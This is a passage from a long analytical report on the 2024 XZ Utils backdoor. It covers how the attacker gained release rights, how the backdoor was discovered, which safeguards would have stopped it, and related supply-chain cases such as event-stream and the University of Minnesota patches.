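If nobody had ever acted on anything Tan sent, Collin would have merged none of his patches and granted him no rights. Tan could still have posted to the mailing list and published his own modified copy of XZ Utils, as anyone can with open-source code. But no distribution would have had a reason to ship that copy, so he would have had practically no authority over other people's servers.

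Removing the persuasion links in late February 2024 has a different result, because Tan already had his permissions by then. No known message asked Debian's packager to upload 5.6.0, so if persuasion covers only explicit requests, the backdoor still reaches Debian testing and Ubuntu's development version. Stopping it also requires removing the packagers' habit of taking releases from an upstream they trust. That habit gave Tan much more authority than his emails to Fedora or the bug reports in favour of 5.6.1.

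If the trust had remained but sshd had not loaded liblzma, this particular backdoor would have failed. Arch Linux, which shipped the same release, came close to that situation.

Tan would have kept most of this authority, though. Debian's package installer runs with administrative rights and uses liblzma to unpack updates, so a later malicious release could still have taken control of the machine. The attacker would have needed a new payload and would have lost the convenience of a login server already listening for connections.

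If nobody had run Tan's code, he could only have tried to persuade administrators to type harmful commands, and he would have had to do this for every server. In the real attack, persuading a maintainer and having a packager take the release was enough to reach a whole distribution, because each machine then installed and ran the same code.

### How a chain of uncertain steps adds up

When an attack needs several uncertain steps, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of their probabilities. Each figure below is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have. The figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for XZ Utils.

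| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The maintainer accepts the newcomer's patches | 0.8 |
| The maintainer shares release rights within six months | 0.1 |
| The hidden code gets past the maintainer and the packagers | 0.5 |
| A stable distribution ships it before anyone notices | 0.4 |
| The target program still loads the library | 0.75 |

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.012

An attacker who gives up after six months therefore has a 1.2 per cent chance of success.

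An attacker who stays longer is more likely to get release rights. If the chance is 10 per cent in every half-year, an attacker who stays for two years has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, chance of getting them. This raises the chance for the whole chain to about 4.1 per cent.

Targeting several projects improves an attacker's odds even more. An attacker who spends two years on each of ten projects, with the same independent 4.1 per cent chance at each, has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.041)¹⁰, or about 34 per cent, of succeeding at least once.

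It could also be affordable. Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, estimates that two years of full-time work by a competent engineer would probably cost less than a million dollars, and that writing the exploit might cost another million or so. With the invented figures, the attacker would get release rights at just over a quarter of the projects and pay for an exploit only there, so each attempt would cost about $1.3 million on average and each success roughly $30 million. Cox thinks a hidden way into most of the internet's Linux SSH servers could be worth billions.

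Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the attacker's chances, because the discovery of one backdoor makes maintainers everywhere more careful. Retrying is also much easier at some steps than at others. A newcomer whose patch is rejected can send another the next week, but a contributor caught with a backdoor loses the identity and all the trust attached to it. Tan did get a second try at a late step, because people accepted his explanation for the errors in 5.6.0.

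Lins and colleagues compare this kind of trust with proof of stake, in which someone's influence over a cryptocurrency depends on how many of its tokens they hold. Proof of stake is supposed to be safe because an attacker would need most of the tokens. In an open-source project, influence goes to whoever contributes most, and a determined group can easily do more work than a single volunteer.

### Whether least privilege failed

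The login server, sshd, is the clearest case of a program with more authority than its job required. On Debian, it ran with full administrative rights and loaded a compression library just to send systemd a short message. Cox calls Debian's relaxed approach to sshd's dependencies a key enabler of the attack, in contrast with the OpenSSH developers' care to avoid unnecessary ones.

Tan's release rights are more debatable. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), which uses the XZ attack as a case study, treats the project as a single signing identity and notes that no second person had to approve a release. Collin and Tan actually had separate keys, but either key was enough for a release. A co-maintainer needs to prepare releases, but it is less obvious that he needs to publish them alone, especially when another maintainer could check them.

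One can also argue that least privilege was largely irrelevant to the attack, because Tan, the packagers and sshd all had rights that suited their jobs. On this view, Tan's authority came from other people's belief that his releases were what he said they were, which no permission system records.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) makes the classic argument for this view. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described modifying a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. His compiler recognised the source code of the Unix login command and added a backdoor, so the resulting program accepted a password Thompson knew as well as the user's own.

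Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so Thompson added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever somebody used it to build a new compiler from its own source. Thompson could then delete both from the source. After that, clean compiler source produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login command from clean source.

The compiler needed only to read source code and write programs for this to work, and least privilege would allow any compiler to do that. Yet Thompson could log in as any user on a system whose login command it had compiled. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He also suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software might matter more than trusting a claim that it contains no hidden code.

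According to Cox, Thompson got the idea from a 1974 US Air Force review of the Multics operating system, and his working version took 99 lines of C and a 20-line shell script. Cox adds that attackers today don't need anything so sophisticated, because they can offer to help a maintainer.

Thompson's argument only partly fits XZ Utils. He held that no amount of reading source code would protect a user, and in his attack the source was clean. Tan's altered macro file, however, was in the tarball, where a careful reader could have found it, though it was hard to spot.

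Thompson's point about people applies better, because packagers had to decide whether to trust Tan and had only his work to go on. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion of this problem among 12 participants from six US government agencies. Some favoured trusting nobody by default, and the group heard that some organisations check the identity of every open-source maintainer. Others thought reputation could partly replace identity. Customers know who a commercial supplier is but cannot see how it writes its software, while users of open source can see the work but may not know who did it. Tan would have done well on reputation because he had done two years of useful public work.

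The participants also discussed how hard it is to judge intent. They noted that a good way to write a malicious commit is to copy a textbook programming mistake, because the author of the commit can then say it was an accident. Git's history can't show whether the person who changed a line meant harm.

Miller and Shapiro distinguished two meanings of "privilege", permission and authority, and much of this dispute depends on which one is used. If privilege means permission, the library inside sshd clearly had too much, while Tan's own rights were mostly suitable. Tan had far too much as well if it means authority, since nobody needs control of login servers to maintain a compression library.

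Reading least privilege as a limit on authority describes the danger better, but no design can satisfy it completely. Even if Debian had confined liblzma so strictly that it could only take in bytes and return other bytes, the library would still have unpacked Debian's updates. A malicious version could have returned altered program files, and the machine would have installed them unless it also checked the files after unpacking. Whoever supplies a decompressor has some authority over everything it unpacks. Least privilege did fail in sshd, where the excess authority was large and easy to avoid, but a good part of Tan's authority was inherent in maintaining a decompressor.

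### Whether counting persuasion makes authority limitless

Anyone can email anyone, and the recipient might do what the sender asks. If persuasion counts as authority, it seems that everybody has authority over everything and the concept is useless.

Harrison and colleagues dealt with an early form of this objection. They wanted to know whether a system was "safe", meaning that nobody could get access to a file without its owner's agreement. But owners often give rights away, and whoever receives a right may pass it on, so they considered no system safe in that strict sense. They therefore removed the "reliable" subjects from the matrix before running the test, meaning those who could pass on a right but whom the owner trusts not to. The test then shows whether the right could leak without those subjects' help.

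In early 2022, no stranger could get commit access to XZ Utils without Collin, so the test gives a reassuring result if he is removed. That result holds only if he belonged among the reliable subjects. He was honest, but a reliable subject must also be someone who would never give the right to an attacker. Nobody could safely assume that of Collin, who was overworked and had long thought about finding a co-maintainer. The test therefore shows that the repository's protection depended on his judgement, not that everyone had unlimited authority.

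Another approach is to count how many people have to co-operate. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, worked out how many actors are necessary and sufficient to share information in a formal model of access rights. The same kind of count can include people who help without knowing it. For the first backdoored release to reach Debian testing, two people outside the operation had to help: Collin, by sharing control, and the packager, by accepting the release. A stranger asking for logins would need approval from the administrator of each server.

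An analyst can also use probabilities to separate these cases, by setting a threshold between a one-in-25 chance of reaching thousands of servers, which deserves attention, and a one-in-a-billion chance, which does not. The threshold is a judgement and the probabilities are rough, so they are better for comparing parties than for producing exact figures. The objection does hold against a yes-or-no version of the persuasion rule, because the answer would nearly always be yes.

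### What can still be bounded when people are involved

Miller and Shapiro define authority only for programs that run on a base system and must obey its rules. In their model, a program can contact another only if it already has a connection to it or receives one from a program that has one. Two groups of programs with no connection between them therefore stay separate. This lets an analyst reliably rule out some kinds of authority, but only say that the rest are possible.

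People can contact each other without an introduction. Tan had no connection to Collin until he wrote to a public mailing list. A map of who can email whom has a path between almost any two people, so in nearly every case it shows only that one could influence the other. Tan's control over sshd through code fits Miller and Shapiro's definition well, but extending the definition to his influence over Collin requires estimates of what a person will do.

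Even for programs, analysis has limits. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible protection system, whether a right can leak. Researchers have shown that the question can be settled for at least three particular systems, but Miller and Shapiro warn that readers often take the proof to mean it can never be settled.

Even authority gained by persuading people is limited to what those people can do. Collin could propose Tan as a maintainer of the Linux kernel's xz code, but other kernel developers had to accept the proposal, so Tan could not get code into the kernel by influencing Collin alone.

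An analyst can also check code links without guessing at anyone's motives. On Gentoo, sshd did not load liblzma, so Tan could not use the library to run code inside sshd, however much Collin trusted him. A change to how Gentoo built sshd could remove that limit, so the graph must also include the people who can make that change.

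## How the backdoor was found and which safeguards would have stopped it

Andres Freund found the backdoor while running small performance tests on a Debian machine. The MetaFilter discussion *Tar Trap Caught* reproduces his account from the social network Mastodon. The tests needed a system with little else running, so he checked what was using the processor and saw sshd using a surprising amount of processor time on logins that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. He ran a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. Much of the time went into liblzma, but the profiler could not match it to any named function. That made him suspicious, and he remembered an odd warning he had seen from Valgrind, a memory checker.

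### Half a second

Freund measured the delay by trying to log in to his own machine with a username that didn't exist. The attempt took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored liblzma was installed and 0.807 seconds after. The login program on the user's side used the same processor time in both runs, so the extra half second came from the server. Freund traced it to the backdoor's search of the symbol tables, which list where each function sits in memory.

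He could also show the problem without logging in. On his older system, sshd took about half a second to print its help text, but only about a hundredth of a second when he set an environment variable that normally indicates a terminal. Nothing a compression library legitimately does would make the command about fifty times slower when no terminal is present.

Freund first thought somebody had tampered with Debian's package, so he sent a preliminary report to Debian's security team. After finding the altered macro file in upstream's own tarballs, he also wrote to a private mailing list where distributions share news of serious flaws. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates both reports to 28 March 2024. Red Hat assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2024-3094, and one distribution informed CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

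The public warning followed on 29 March. Solar Designer later explained on Openwall's mailing list that people were still making new findings before then, and that private feedback had improved Freund's text. Florian Weimer had isolated the hidden object file, and Vegard Nossum had written the script for checking a machine. Freund apologised for publishing just before a holiday weekend. Collin later wrote in his review notes for Tukaani that with a backdoor, "fast full disclosure is the only correct way".

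### The false repair

Testers could have found the backdoor earlier through the Valgrind errors of early March, but Tan diverted them with real ifunc fixes, a false fix for the errors, and an invented reason for replacing the two test files. Collin's notes confirm that one of the ifunc fixes addressed a real bug, although Tan left a digit out of the bug's number.

Freund considered whether someone had broken into Tan's computer and was using his account. He thought this less likely than Tan's own involvement, because Tan had discussed these "fixes" on several mailing lists over a period of weeks. An intruder would have had to carry on those conversations without the real Tan noticing.

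### Was it luck?

Security writer Bruce Schneier wrote the following week that the cybersecurity world "got really lucky" and that the discovery was pretty much an accident. Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen also cited extreme luck but praised Freund's diligence in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a 2025 post on his blog, Optimized by Otto. The hosts of Oxide and Friends, a technology podcast on which Freund appeared, credited his habit of digging into details.

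Freund noticed the symptom partly by luck, because the attacker had written a slow search and Freund happened to need a quiet machine while it was running. After that, he relied on skill and on open code. He could read the build files, compare the tarball with the repository and follow the program's execution with ordinary debugging tools. Lins and colleagues similarly argue that open source lets many different experts work on an investigation quickly.

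The code was public, but nobody found the backdoor by reading it. Version 5.6.0 had been out for 33 days when Freund sent his private reports, and packagers at several distributions had imported it. Fedora's packagers had even looked into errors that the backdoor caused. Nobody is known to have reported before Freund that the tarball did not match the repository. A commenter at LWN argued that this mismatch made the backdoor easy to spot, which was true once somebody had a reason to compare the two.

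An example with invented figures shows how early discovery can be uncertain even when eventual discovery is almost certain. Suppose each affected machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of having a user who notices the delay and traces it. With 2,000 affected machines over five weeks, the chance that somebody finds the backdoor is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With a million servers, discovery within a week is practically certain.

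If the attacker had removed the delay, making discovery 100 times less likely per machine, the chance of discovery during the five weeks of testing would have fallen to about 1 per cent. With a million servers, it would still have been about 63 per cent in their first week. This calculation treats all users alike, although testers are probably more curious than the average administrator. Even so, a widely installed backdoor with visible symptoms would probably have been found eventually, but finding it before Ubuntu 24.04 came out took a good deal of luck.

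One discovery also cannot show how often such attacks fail, since a backdoor that nobody has found appears in no statistics.

### A second reader for every change

In April 2024, Lins and colleagues compared well-known safeguards with the steps of the attack. They ran no experiments, and they describe this part of their work as speculation. One of their suggestions is compulsory review, which GitHub can enforce by blocking changes to a project's main branch until a set number of other people have approved them.

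This rule would have stopped Tan from adding the two test files alone, but Collin would probably have approved them. Collin read code carefully. In February 2024, the month the files arrived, he corrected an off-by-one error in a decoder change that Tan had written at Collin's request. But a reviewer can't check a binary test file that way. Reviewers of the repository would also have missed the trigger, because Tan put it only in the tarballs.

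A narrower rule from the same study fits this case better. A project can store the commands that generate a test file and run them when the tests start, instead of storing the file itself. It is much harder to hide 88 kilobytes of machine code in a short, readable generator. In his notes, Collin now mentions possibly adding proper test files along with a program to generate them.

An attacker who faced strict review could switch to deliberate programming mistakes that open a security hole, which Lins and colleagues call "bugdoors".

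Review also takes a lot of a small project's time. Collin had no second reader for over a decade, and the first one he got was Tan. A rule requiring two approvals might even have helped Tan, because the project would have needed a second maintainer. One participant in the July 2025 government summit that Hamer and colleagues recorded thought that nobody really checks what one maintainer of a large project adds, although in theory the other 99 do.

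### Two people for every release

The right to publish tarballs was the only one the attack required. If each release had needed a second signature, Tan would have had to get the altered macro file past Collin. That signature would have offered little protection unless Collin had rebuilt the tarball himself.

Rebuilding a tarball works best when two honest people get identical results. In May 2024, Collin changed the release process so that only two files in a tarball would still vary, because they record a creation date (Collin, 2024). If Tan's releases had been this predictable, a changed macro file would have stood out. A two-person rule combined with reproducible tarballs would very probably have stopped the attack in the form it took.

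An attacker could supply the second person too, using another false identity. Lins and colleagues point to the anonymity network Tor as a stricter model. Tor's directory authorities decide by majority which machines belong to the network, and their operators are a small, hand-picked group whom the Tor community knows personally.

XZ Utils could hardly have required two people to approve changes. With two maintainers, one illness or holiday would delay a security fix, and most small projects have only one maintainer. A packager from a distribution could act as the second person, which would move some of the work to an organisation with more people.

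Lins and colleagues also propose public logs of releases. A log alone would not have helped here, because it exposes releases signed with a stolen key, and Tan openly used his own. It would help if each entry also named the exact source version, so that others could rebuild the release and compare it with the published one.

### Building from the repository

Building from the repository would have stopped the attack, because the backdoor's trigger was never in the repository, but this was not the usual practice. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that a code-hosting site generates from the repository. The team could not identify the exact origin of nine others, and the rest came from separately prepared tarballs or other channels.

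Debian's developers disagreed about how much a general switch from tarballs to Git would have achieved. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that the attacker would have put the trigger in the repository too. Another developer replied that more people now build and test from the repository, which might have improved the chance of someone noticing. The attacker's behaviour gives this reply some support, because Tan kept the trigger out of Git even though including it would have been simpler.

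Some distributions cannot easily switch to building xz from its repository. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that NixOS builds its basic tools from a very small set of starting programs and needs xz early to unpack the source code of other tools. Building xz from the repository requires autoconf, which generates the configure script, but NixOS needs xz to build autoconf. The tarball avoids this circular dependency because it already contains the script.

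Automatically generated archives also lack a developer's signature, so the distribution has to trust GitHub instead. Malka accepts this tradeoff because breaking into GitHub is harder than becoming a dishonest maintainer. Switching to these archives takes almost no effort for upstream volunteers who already work in public. Not all of them do, and the maintainer of the Postfix mail server has said he would never want to share code before releasing it.

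### Comparing the tarball with the repository

A distribution that keeps using tarballs can check them against the repository, but a plain comparison produces many false alarms because legitimate tarballs also differ from it. Malka cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl and regards the difference as a feature.

One solution is to make the tarball reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it exactly. PostgreSQL, the database Freund works on, already does this. The blog post *Towards reproducible minimal source code tarballs* proposes reproducible archives that contain only source files. Both methods depend on every upstream project changing its release process.

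Malka proposes that NixOS build xz from the tarball as before, then build it again from the repository once the necessary tools exist, and compare the results. If the tarball's extra files are harmless, the finished programs should match bit for bit.

This double build would have exposed the backdoor on Debian or Fedora, but might not have on NixOS. The hidden script stopped unless the build was for a Debian or RPM package, so both NixOS builds would probably have been clean and identical. An attacker who expects the test can restrict the backdoor to certain builds in the same way, or move the trigger to the repository so that both builds include it. The test requires little work upstream, but somebody at the distribution has to investigate each mismatch.

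Kekäläinen did such checks by hand in October 2025. He downloaded a series of Debian's xz packages, verified the signatures and compared the files with Git. The only discrepancy he found between Debian's archive and its Git repository for the latest package was a changelog timestamp that was almost five minutes off. He considered it a maintainer's mistake. Open Source Security (2025), a podcast that interviewed him, described the backdoor as nearly impossible to detect. That is fair for a packager reading a large release by eye, but automated double builds would have a better chance of detecting it.

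Malware scanners are another option. Vu and colleagues tested six open-source scanners on collections of harmless and malicious Linux software. Most gave many false alarms and rarely caught real malware. The team also interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions and found that only Wolfi, whose parent company employs three of the researchers, was actively scanning. Language models may do better than these scanners. Kekäläinen suggests asking a model to look for suspicious changes in the differences between two releases, and participants at the 2025 summit listed finding malicious commits as one of their uses for such models.

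### Keeping liblzma away from the login server

The easiest way to stop this attack was to keep liblzma out of sshd. In an update to Freund's thread on 17 April 2024, Solar Designer reported that OpenSSH's developers had written their own code to notify systemd when sshd starts. They planned to include it in version 9.8 that summer. Distributions could then drop the patch that linked sshd to libsystemd, which in turn loaded liblzma.

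A small piece of code, written once, removed the route this payload used and required no work from Collin. It would have stopped the payload completely, but not a later one aimed at Debian's package installer.

Isolation is a more general safeguard. Lins and colleagues suggest running third-party libraries in separate processes with few privileges. Android did this with its media decoders after the Stagefright security flaws, and web browsers isolate many of their components in the same way. Sshd already divides itself into processes, but that did not stop the backdoor because the library was loaded before the division took effect.

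If liblzma had run in its own process, it could not have altered sshd's table of function addresses, though it could still have returned false data. The extra processes slow programs somewhat, but Lins and colleagues see the developers' time as the main obstacle. Each program needs its own design, and they knew of no general tool to automate the work. Many of the developers who would have to do it are volunteers.

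### Checking who a maintainer is

An identity check would require contributors who have done good work to prove who they are before they receive rights over a project. Debian already has a form of this check. Before it adds a new packager's key to its keyring, existing members must meet the person, look at proof of identity and sign the key. For projects whose members never meet, Lins and colleagues suggest digital identity systems such as the European Union's eIDAS.

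Whether identity verification would have stopped Tan depends on who was behind the name. A lone attacker might have given up, but a government could have supplied real documents or used a real person willing to lend a name. Lins and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also steal identities, or bribe or extort the people who hold them. A verified name would at least have given investigators somewhere to start, and prosecution is impossible without one. Stronger passwords and signed commits would not have helped, because nobody had stolen Tan's account.

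Requiring contributors to identify themselves could seriously harm honest people. Some developers work on privacy tools that their governments dislike, and publishing their names could put them in danger. Collin would also have had to ask his only regular helper for identity papers and risk losing him.

At the 2025 summit, participants noted an increase in foreign influence in open source, and some raised the possibility of banning software if authorities found that influence inappropriate. Others replied that identity checks go against the nature of the open-source community. A ban based on nationality would not have reliably caught Tan, because nobody knows where he was.

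### Watching for unusual behaviour

In their 2025 proposal, Welsh and colleagues suggest monitoring social and technical signs together. For each project, software would keep a map of its files, its contributors and the relationships between them. It would look for files that meet two conditions:

S_selected = S_R ∩ S_I

A file would get a more thorough security check if it were connected with a changed relationship between contributors that was strong enough, and if one contributor's influence over the file had also passed a threshold.

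The team illustrated the idea with Tan's record. He was most central to the project's network of files and authors around the times of the malicious changes, and he made some of his commits at unusual hours. The team also measured features of his writing on GitHub, such as sentence length and punctuation, and used a program to sort the texts into groups. The texts separated best into two groups, which the team took as a hint that two people had used the account.

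That hint is weak because one person writes differently in a friendly discussion than in an argument about a bug, so a sorting program can find two groups in one person's messages too. Harmless code had also arrived at odd hours. More fundamentally, any honest successor to an overworked maintainer would build new relationships and gain influence over many files. Welsh and colleagues present the work as a research plan and leave the thresholds to be set from a project's normal behaviour.

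False alarms would be hard to avoid because attacks are so rare. Suppose 10,000 projects each gain a new maintainer in a year, and one of those maintainers is hostile. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people would produce about 500 false alarms and at most one correct one. These figures are invented, but a detector would need an extremely low false-alarm rate before a flag justified much suspicion.

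The system would have given Collin a reason to look harder at Tan's files, but it would not have shown him what to look for. An attacker could respond by making smaller changes at regular hours. Much of the burden would fall on volunteers, who would have to deal with the alarms and with people offended by false ones.

### Paying maintainers or taking work off them

Funding addresses the problem at the start of the attack, when Collin had more work than he had time to do. Lins and colleagues argue that paid maintainers can spend more hours on review and are less likely to pass sensitive jobs to people they can't fully trust. They also suggest that companies lend developers to projects with overloaded maintainers. In 2022, a known engineer working a few days a month would have given Collin much of the help that Tan gave him.

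Paying Collin to maintain XZ Utils might not have prevented the backdoor. Besides limited time, he had mentioned long-term mental health problems, which a salary would not have cured. He would probably still have wanted a co-maintainer, and Tan would have been a strong candidate. An attacker could also apply for the paid position or pick a project without funding.

Even so, this is the only safeguard in the study that gives volunteers something instead of asking more of them. Participants at the 2025 summit wanted support for small projects, including those whose maintainers may not want to adopt new security practices. They said Alpha-Omega, a funding programme for open-source security, had succeeded in its work with the workflow tool Apache Airflow.

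### What had changed by late 2026

XZ Utils changed its releases more than its staffing. Collin published clean versions on 29 May 2024, along with his completed review of Tan's commits. He also decided to leave generated documentation out of later tarballs, so that they would contain fewer files that nobody reads. The malicious test files remain in the project's history because Collin and others decided against rewriting it. According to his statement for Tukaani, he opened an account on the donation site Liberapay in January 2025. Finnish fundraising law prevents him from accepting donations from people in Finland.

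Collin was still announcing new versions in September 2026, when *XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix* (Collin, 2026) described a memory error that affected 5.8.3 and older versions. Sam James of Gentoo forwarded the notice to a public security list. Version 5.8.5 followed on 3 December. The XZ Utils (2026) release notes for March describe another ordinary bug, a buffer overflow that had been in every version since 5.0.0, though few programs were likely to trigger it.

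The distributions changed unevenly. Arch Linux switched to the repository on the day of Freund's private report, and the operating system Haiku followed two days later. In October 2025, Kekäläinen found that 93 per cent of Debian's source packages were on its code-hosting site, but Debian's rules did not require this, and basic packages such as Bash were missing. More packagers were using tag2upload, a newer system that lets them upload directly from Git, but nothing yet forced the contents of the repository and the archive to match. Kekäläinen had begun to help with the package by 2026, and according to Debian's records he uploaded new versions in January and April.

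GitHub immediately suspended both maintainers' accounts and disabled the repositories. It restored Collin's account on 2 April 2024 and the repositories a week later. It also closed the project's open pull requests and wrongly recorded Collin as having closed them. Before the backdoor was discovered, GitHub already offered required approvals as an optional setting. Lins and colleagues wanted code-hosting sites to go further, by encouraging projects to generate tarballs in public, automated builds and by labelling hand-uploaded files as less trustworthy. In late 2025, Kekäläinen was still warning that a release tarball might not match its repository.

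Lawmakers focused on companies that sell software. In 2021, according to Hamer and colleagues, the United States began requiring government suppliers to provide a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Since 2023, suppliers' chief executives have also had to sign a form stating that their companies follow secure practices. A 2025 executive order required more detailed, machine-readable proof, but another order later that year withdrew that requirement and left the 2023 form in effect. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software manufacturers.

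None of these rules would have revealed Tan's code. A list of components would have correctly included XZ Utils 5.6.1, but that helps a company find affected machines only after someone has discovered the backdoor. Participants at the summit compared the signed forms to kitchen hygiene, because a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food. One reported that some companies were making their projects open source just to avoid the paperwork.

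## Other attempts to gain control through contribution, and how common they are

More than five years before the XZ backdoor, a stranger offered to help with event-stream, a neglected open-source JavaScript library for processing streams of data. The stranger received the right to publish the package and used that right to attack some of its users. Developers have since reported other approaches that resemble Jia Tan's, though the evidence for some of them is weak.

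### The event-stream takeover

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream for fun and published it on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. By 2018 he had stopped using it. Its only updates in a couple of years had been cosmetic changes to its README, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*. Other packages still depended on it, and developers downloaded it about two million times a week.

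A user called right9ctrl offered to maintain event-stream, and Tarr agreed. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* describes a series of meaningful contributions before the handover. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) wrote that sharing publishing rights with contributors was common practice on npm and that he had done it before. He mentions no pressure to hand over the package, and he had little reason to keep it, since he wrote that someone who no longer enjoys maintaining a popular package gets "literally nothing" from it. Neither his statement nor npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) gives the time it took right9ctrl to win his trust.

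On 9 September 2018, according to npm, right9ctrl published version 3.3.6 of event-stream, which installed a new package called flatmap-stream as a dependency. Version 0.1.1 of flatmap-stream contained an attack. As in XZ Utils, the attacker hid encrypted code in what looked like a test file. The decryption key was the short description of whichever package was using the code, so the code worked only inside its target, a Bitcoin wallet app called Copay.

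When one of Copay's own developers then ran a script to build a release, the hidden code wrote more malicious code into a library that the script packed into the app. On a customer's device, that code looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. It sent their details and private keys to the attacker's server, and whoever holds the private keys can spend the money. Copay confirmed that it had shipped the code in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0. npm's analysis gives no figure for losses.

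Tarr had given right9ctrl permission to publish one package. Under the code rule, that permission also gave right9ctrl authority over Copay's builds and then over its customers' wallets. The attacker limited the attack to Copay, so it reached far fewer people than the download count suggests. According to the podcast Changelog, the attack ended after a user found problems in the code and publicly asked why right9ctrl had access. npm removed the malicious versions on 26 November, 78 days after version 3.3.6 came out, which was more than twice as long as the XZ backdoor lasted.

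### A search feature for F-Droid

In April 2024, Hans-Christoph Steiner, a longtime developer of the Android app store F-Droid, said his project had faced a similar attempt. Risky Biz News' *F-Droid narrowly avoided XZ-like incident in 2020* (2024) dates it to June 2020. A new contributor had submitted a search improvement that many users wanted, and spent months asking the team to merge it. Other accounts joined in. One argued that newcomers would never move on to harder tasks if the project turned down everything imperfect, according to 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability*.

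Steiner answered that search had been poor from the start, so there was time to get it right. When he finally examined the code, he found that it allowed SQL injection, in which text typed into a search box can act as a command to the app's database. The team never merged the code, so the flaw reached no users, and the contributor had gained no rights over the project.

Nobody knows whether the contributor meant harm. Steiner wondered at the time whether he was "just paranoid". In 2024 he thought the attempt could have been deliberate, because the contributor had deleted the account when the review began and "random new accounts" had supported the request. A former F-Droid contributor who read the discussion disagreed. One supporter had worked on F-Droid for a long time, another had contributed to many other projects, and beginners often forget to guard against SQL injection. The deleted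 account is weak evidence, because its owner had already said in frustration that he would not come back. It seems more likely that the contributor was an impatient beginner, so the F-Droid case should not count as a confirmed attack.

### Emails to JavaScript projects

On 15 April 2024, two foundations that support open-source projects jointly warned that one of them, the OpenJS Foundation, had received a series of similar emails under different names (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*). The senders urged the foundation to update a popular JavaScript project to fix "any critical vulnerabilities" but named none. They wanted to be made maintainers, although they had done little for the project.

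The foundation gave none of the senders access. It noticed a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects it did not host, and alerted their leaders and CISA. The warning does not name the projects or the senders.

Ginn and Arasaratnam compare this with the way Tan positioned himself, but unlike Tan, the senders asked for control without first doing the work. It was much as if Kumar and Ens had written to Collin on behalf of a candidate nobody knew. The foundation had little to lose by refusing, because the senders weren't useful helpers. The emails show that somebody wanted control of the project, but not that the senders planned a backdoor. Two weeks after Freund's discovery, people were more ready than before to suspect one.

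### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested a different step, the review of a stranger's code. In August 2020 they sent Linux kernel developers five patches under two false names to see whether reviewers would accept "hypocrite commits", the researchers' term for changes that look useful but contain hidden flaws.

Destinyland's Slashdot post *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes LWN's account of the results. One of the five patches was an honest bug fix that the team had sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to contain a bug, but the researchers made a mistake and the patch was valid. Maintainers rejected the other three, which contained real bugs, though not always because of those bugs.

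Three attempts are too few to measure how well review works. Even if reviewers accepted 63 per cent of such patches, they would reject all three about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The false names also had no history in the project, so the experiment could not measure how much an established reputation would have helped.

A later audit of the university's patches is more informative. In April 2021, another developer there posted faulty patches from an experimental bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, thought they were part of the earlier experiment. He banned the university's contributions and proposed removing all its existing ones, which kernel developers then had to recheck. Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* (2021) reports that, of 435 commits, reviewers found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair.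 Another 25 had contained errors that later commits had already fixed.

The audit found nothing malicious, but it did find that maintainers had accepted at least 64 flawed commits, 15 per cent of the total, from well-meaning contributors. A hostile contributor who deliberately submitted similar flaws would have had a fair chance of getting one accepted.

Developers argued about the ethics in the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One commenter, rmayr, was among the four researchers who had first complained to the conference due to publish the work. He argued that the team had experimented on people without their consent and had harmed them by wasting their time, even though nobody was physically hurt. He added that universities have to meet a higher standard than private businesses.

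A commenter called epa said it was absurd to compare a bad patch with the medical experiments that consent rules were written for. Epa argued that an intelligence agency would not ask permission before sending one, and that companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails. Another commenter replied that an employer authorises those emails and staff accept such monitoring as part of the job, whereas nobody in charge of the kernel had agreed to anything. That reply is convincing, and the researchers could have asked one senior kernel developer beforehand without warning the people who would review the patches.

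The researchers withdrew their paper and apologised. The university also apologised, in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The kernel developers had also been unfair, at least for a time. One of them, Pavel Machek, pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021, and asked whether the developers owed it an apology too.

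### Whether XZ was the first serious attack of its kind

An earlier attack on event-stream, which developers used very widely, got working malware into a wallet app that customers installed. Three days after Freund's warning, Cox wrote in his *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that XZ appeared to be "the first serious known supply chain attack" on widely used open-source software, which is wrong if read literally.

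Other attackers had also published malicious versions of established packages by then. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 incidents, the earliest from 2018, in which attackers used stolen credentials on npm and PyPI, the Python registry. Better-known attacks on software suppliers, such as those on SolarWinds in 2020 and 3CX in 2023, don't contradict Cox because both companies sold proprietary products.

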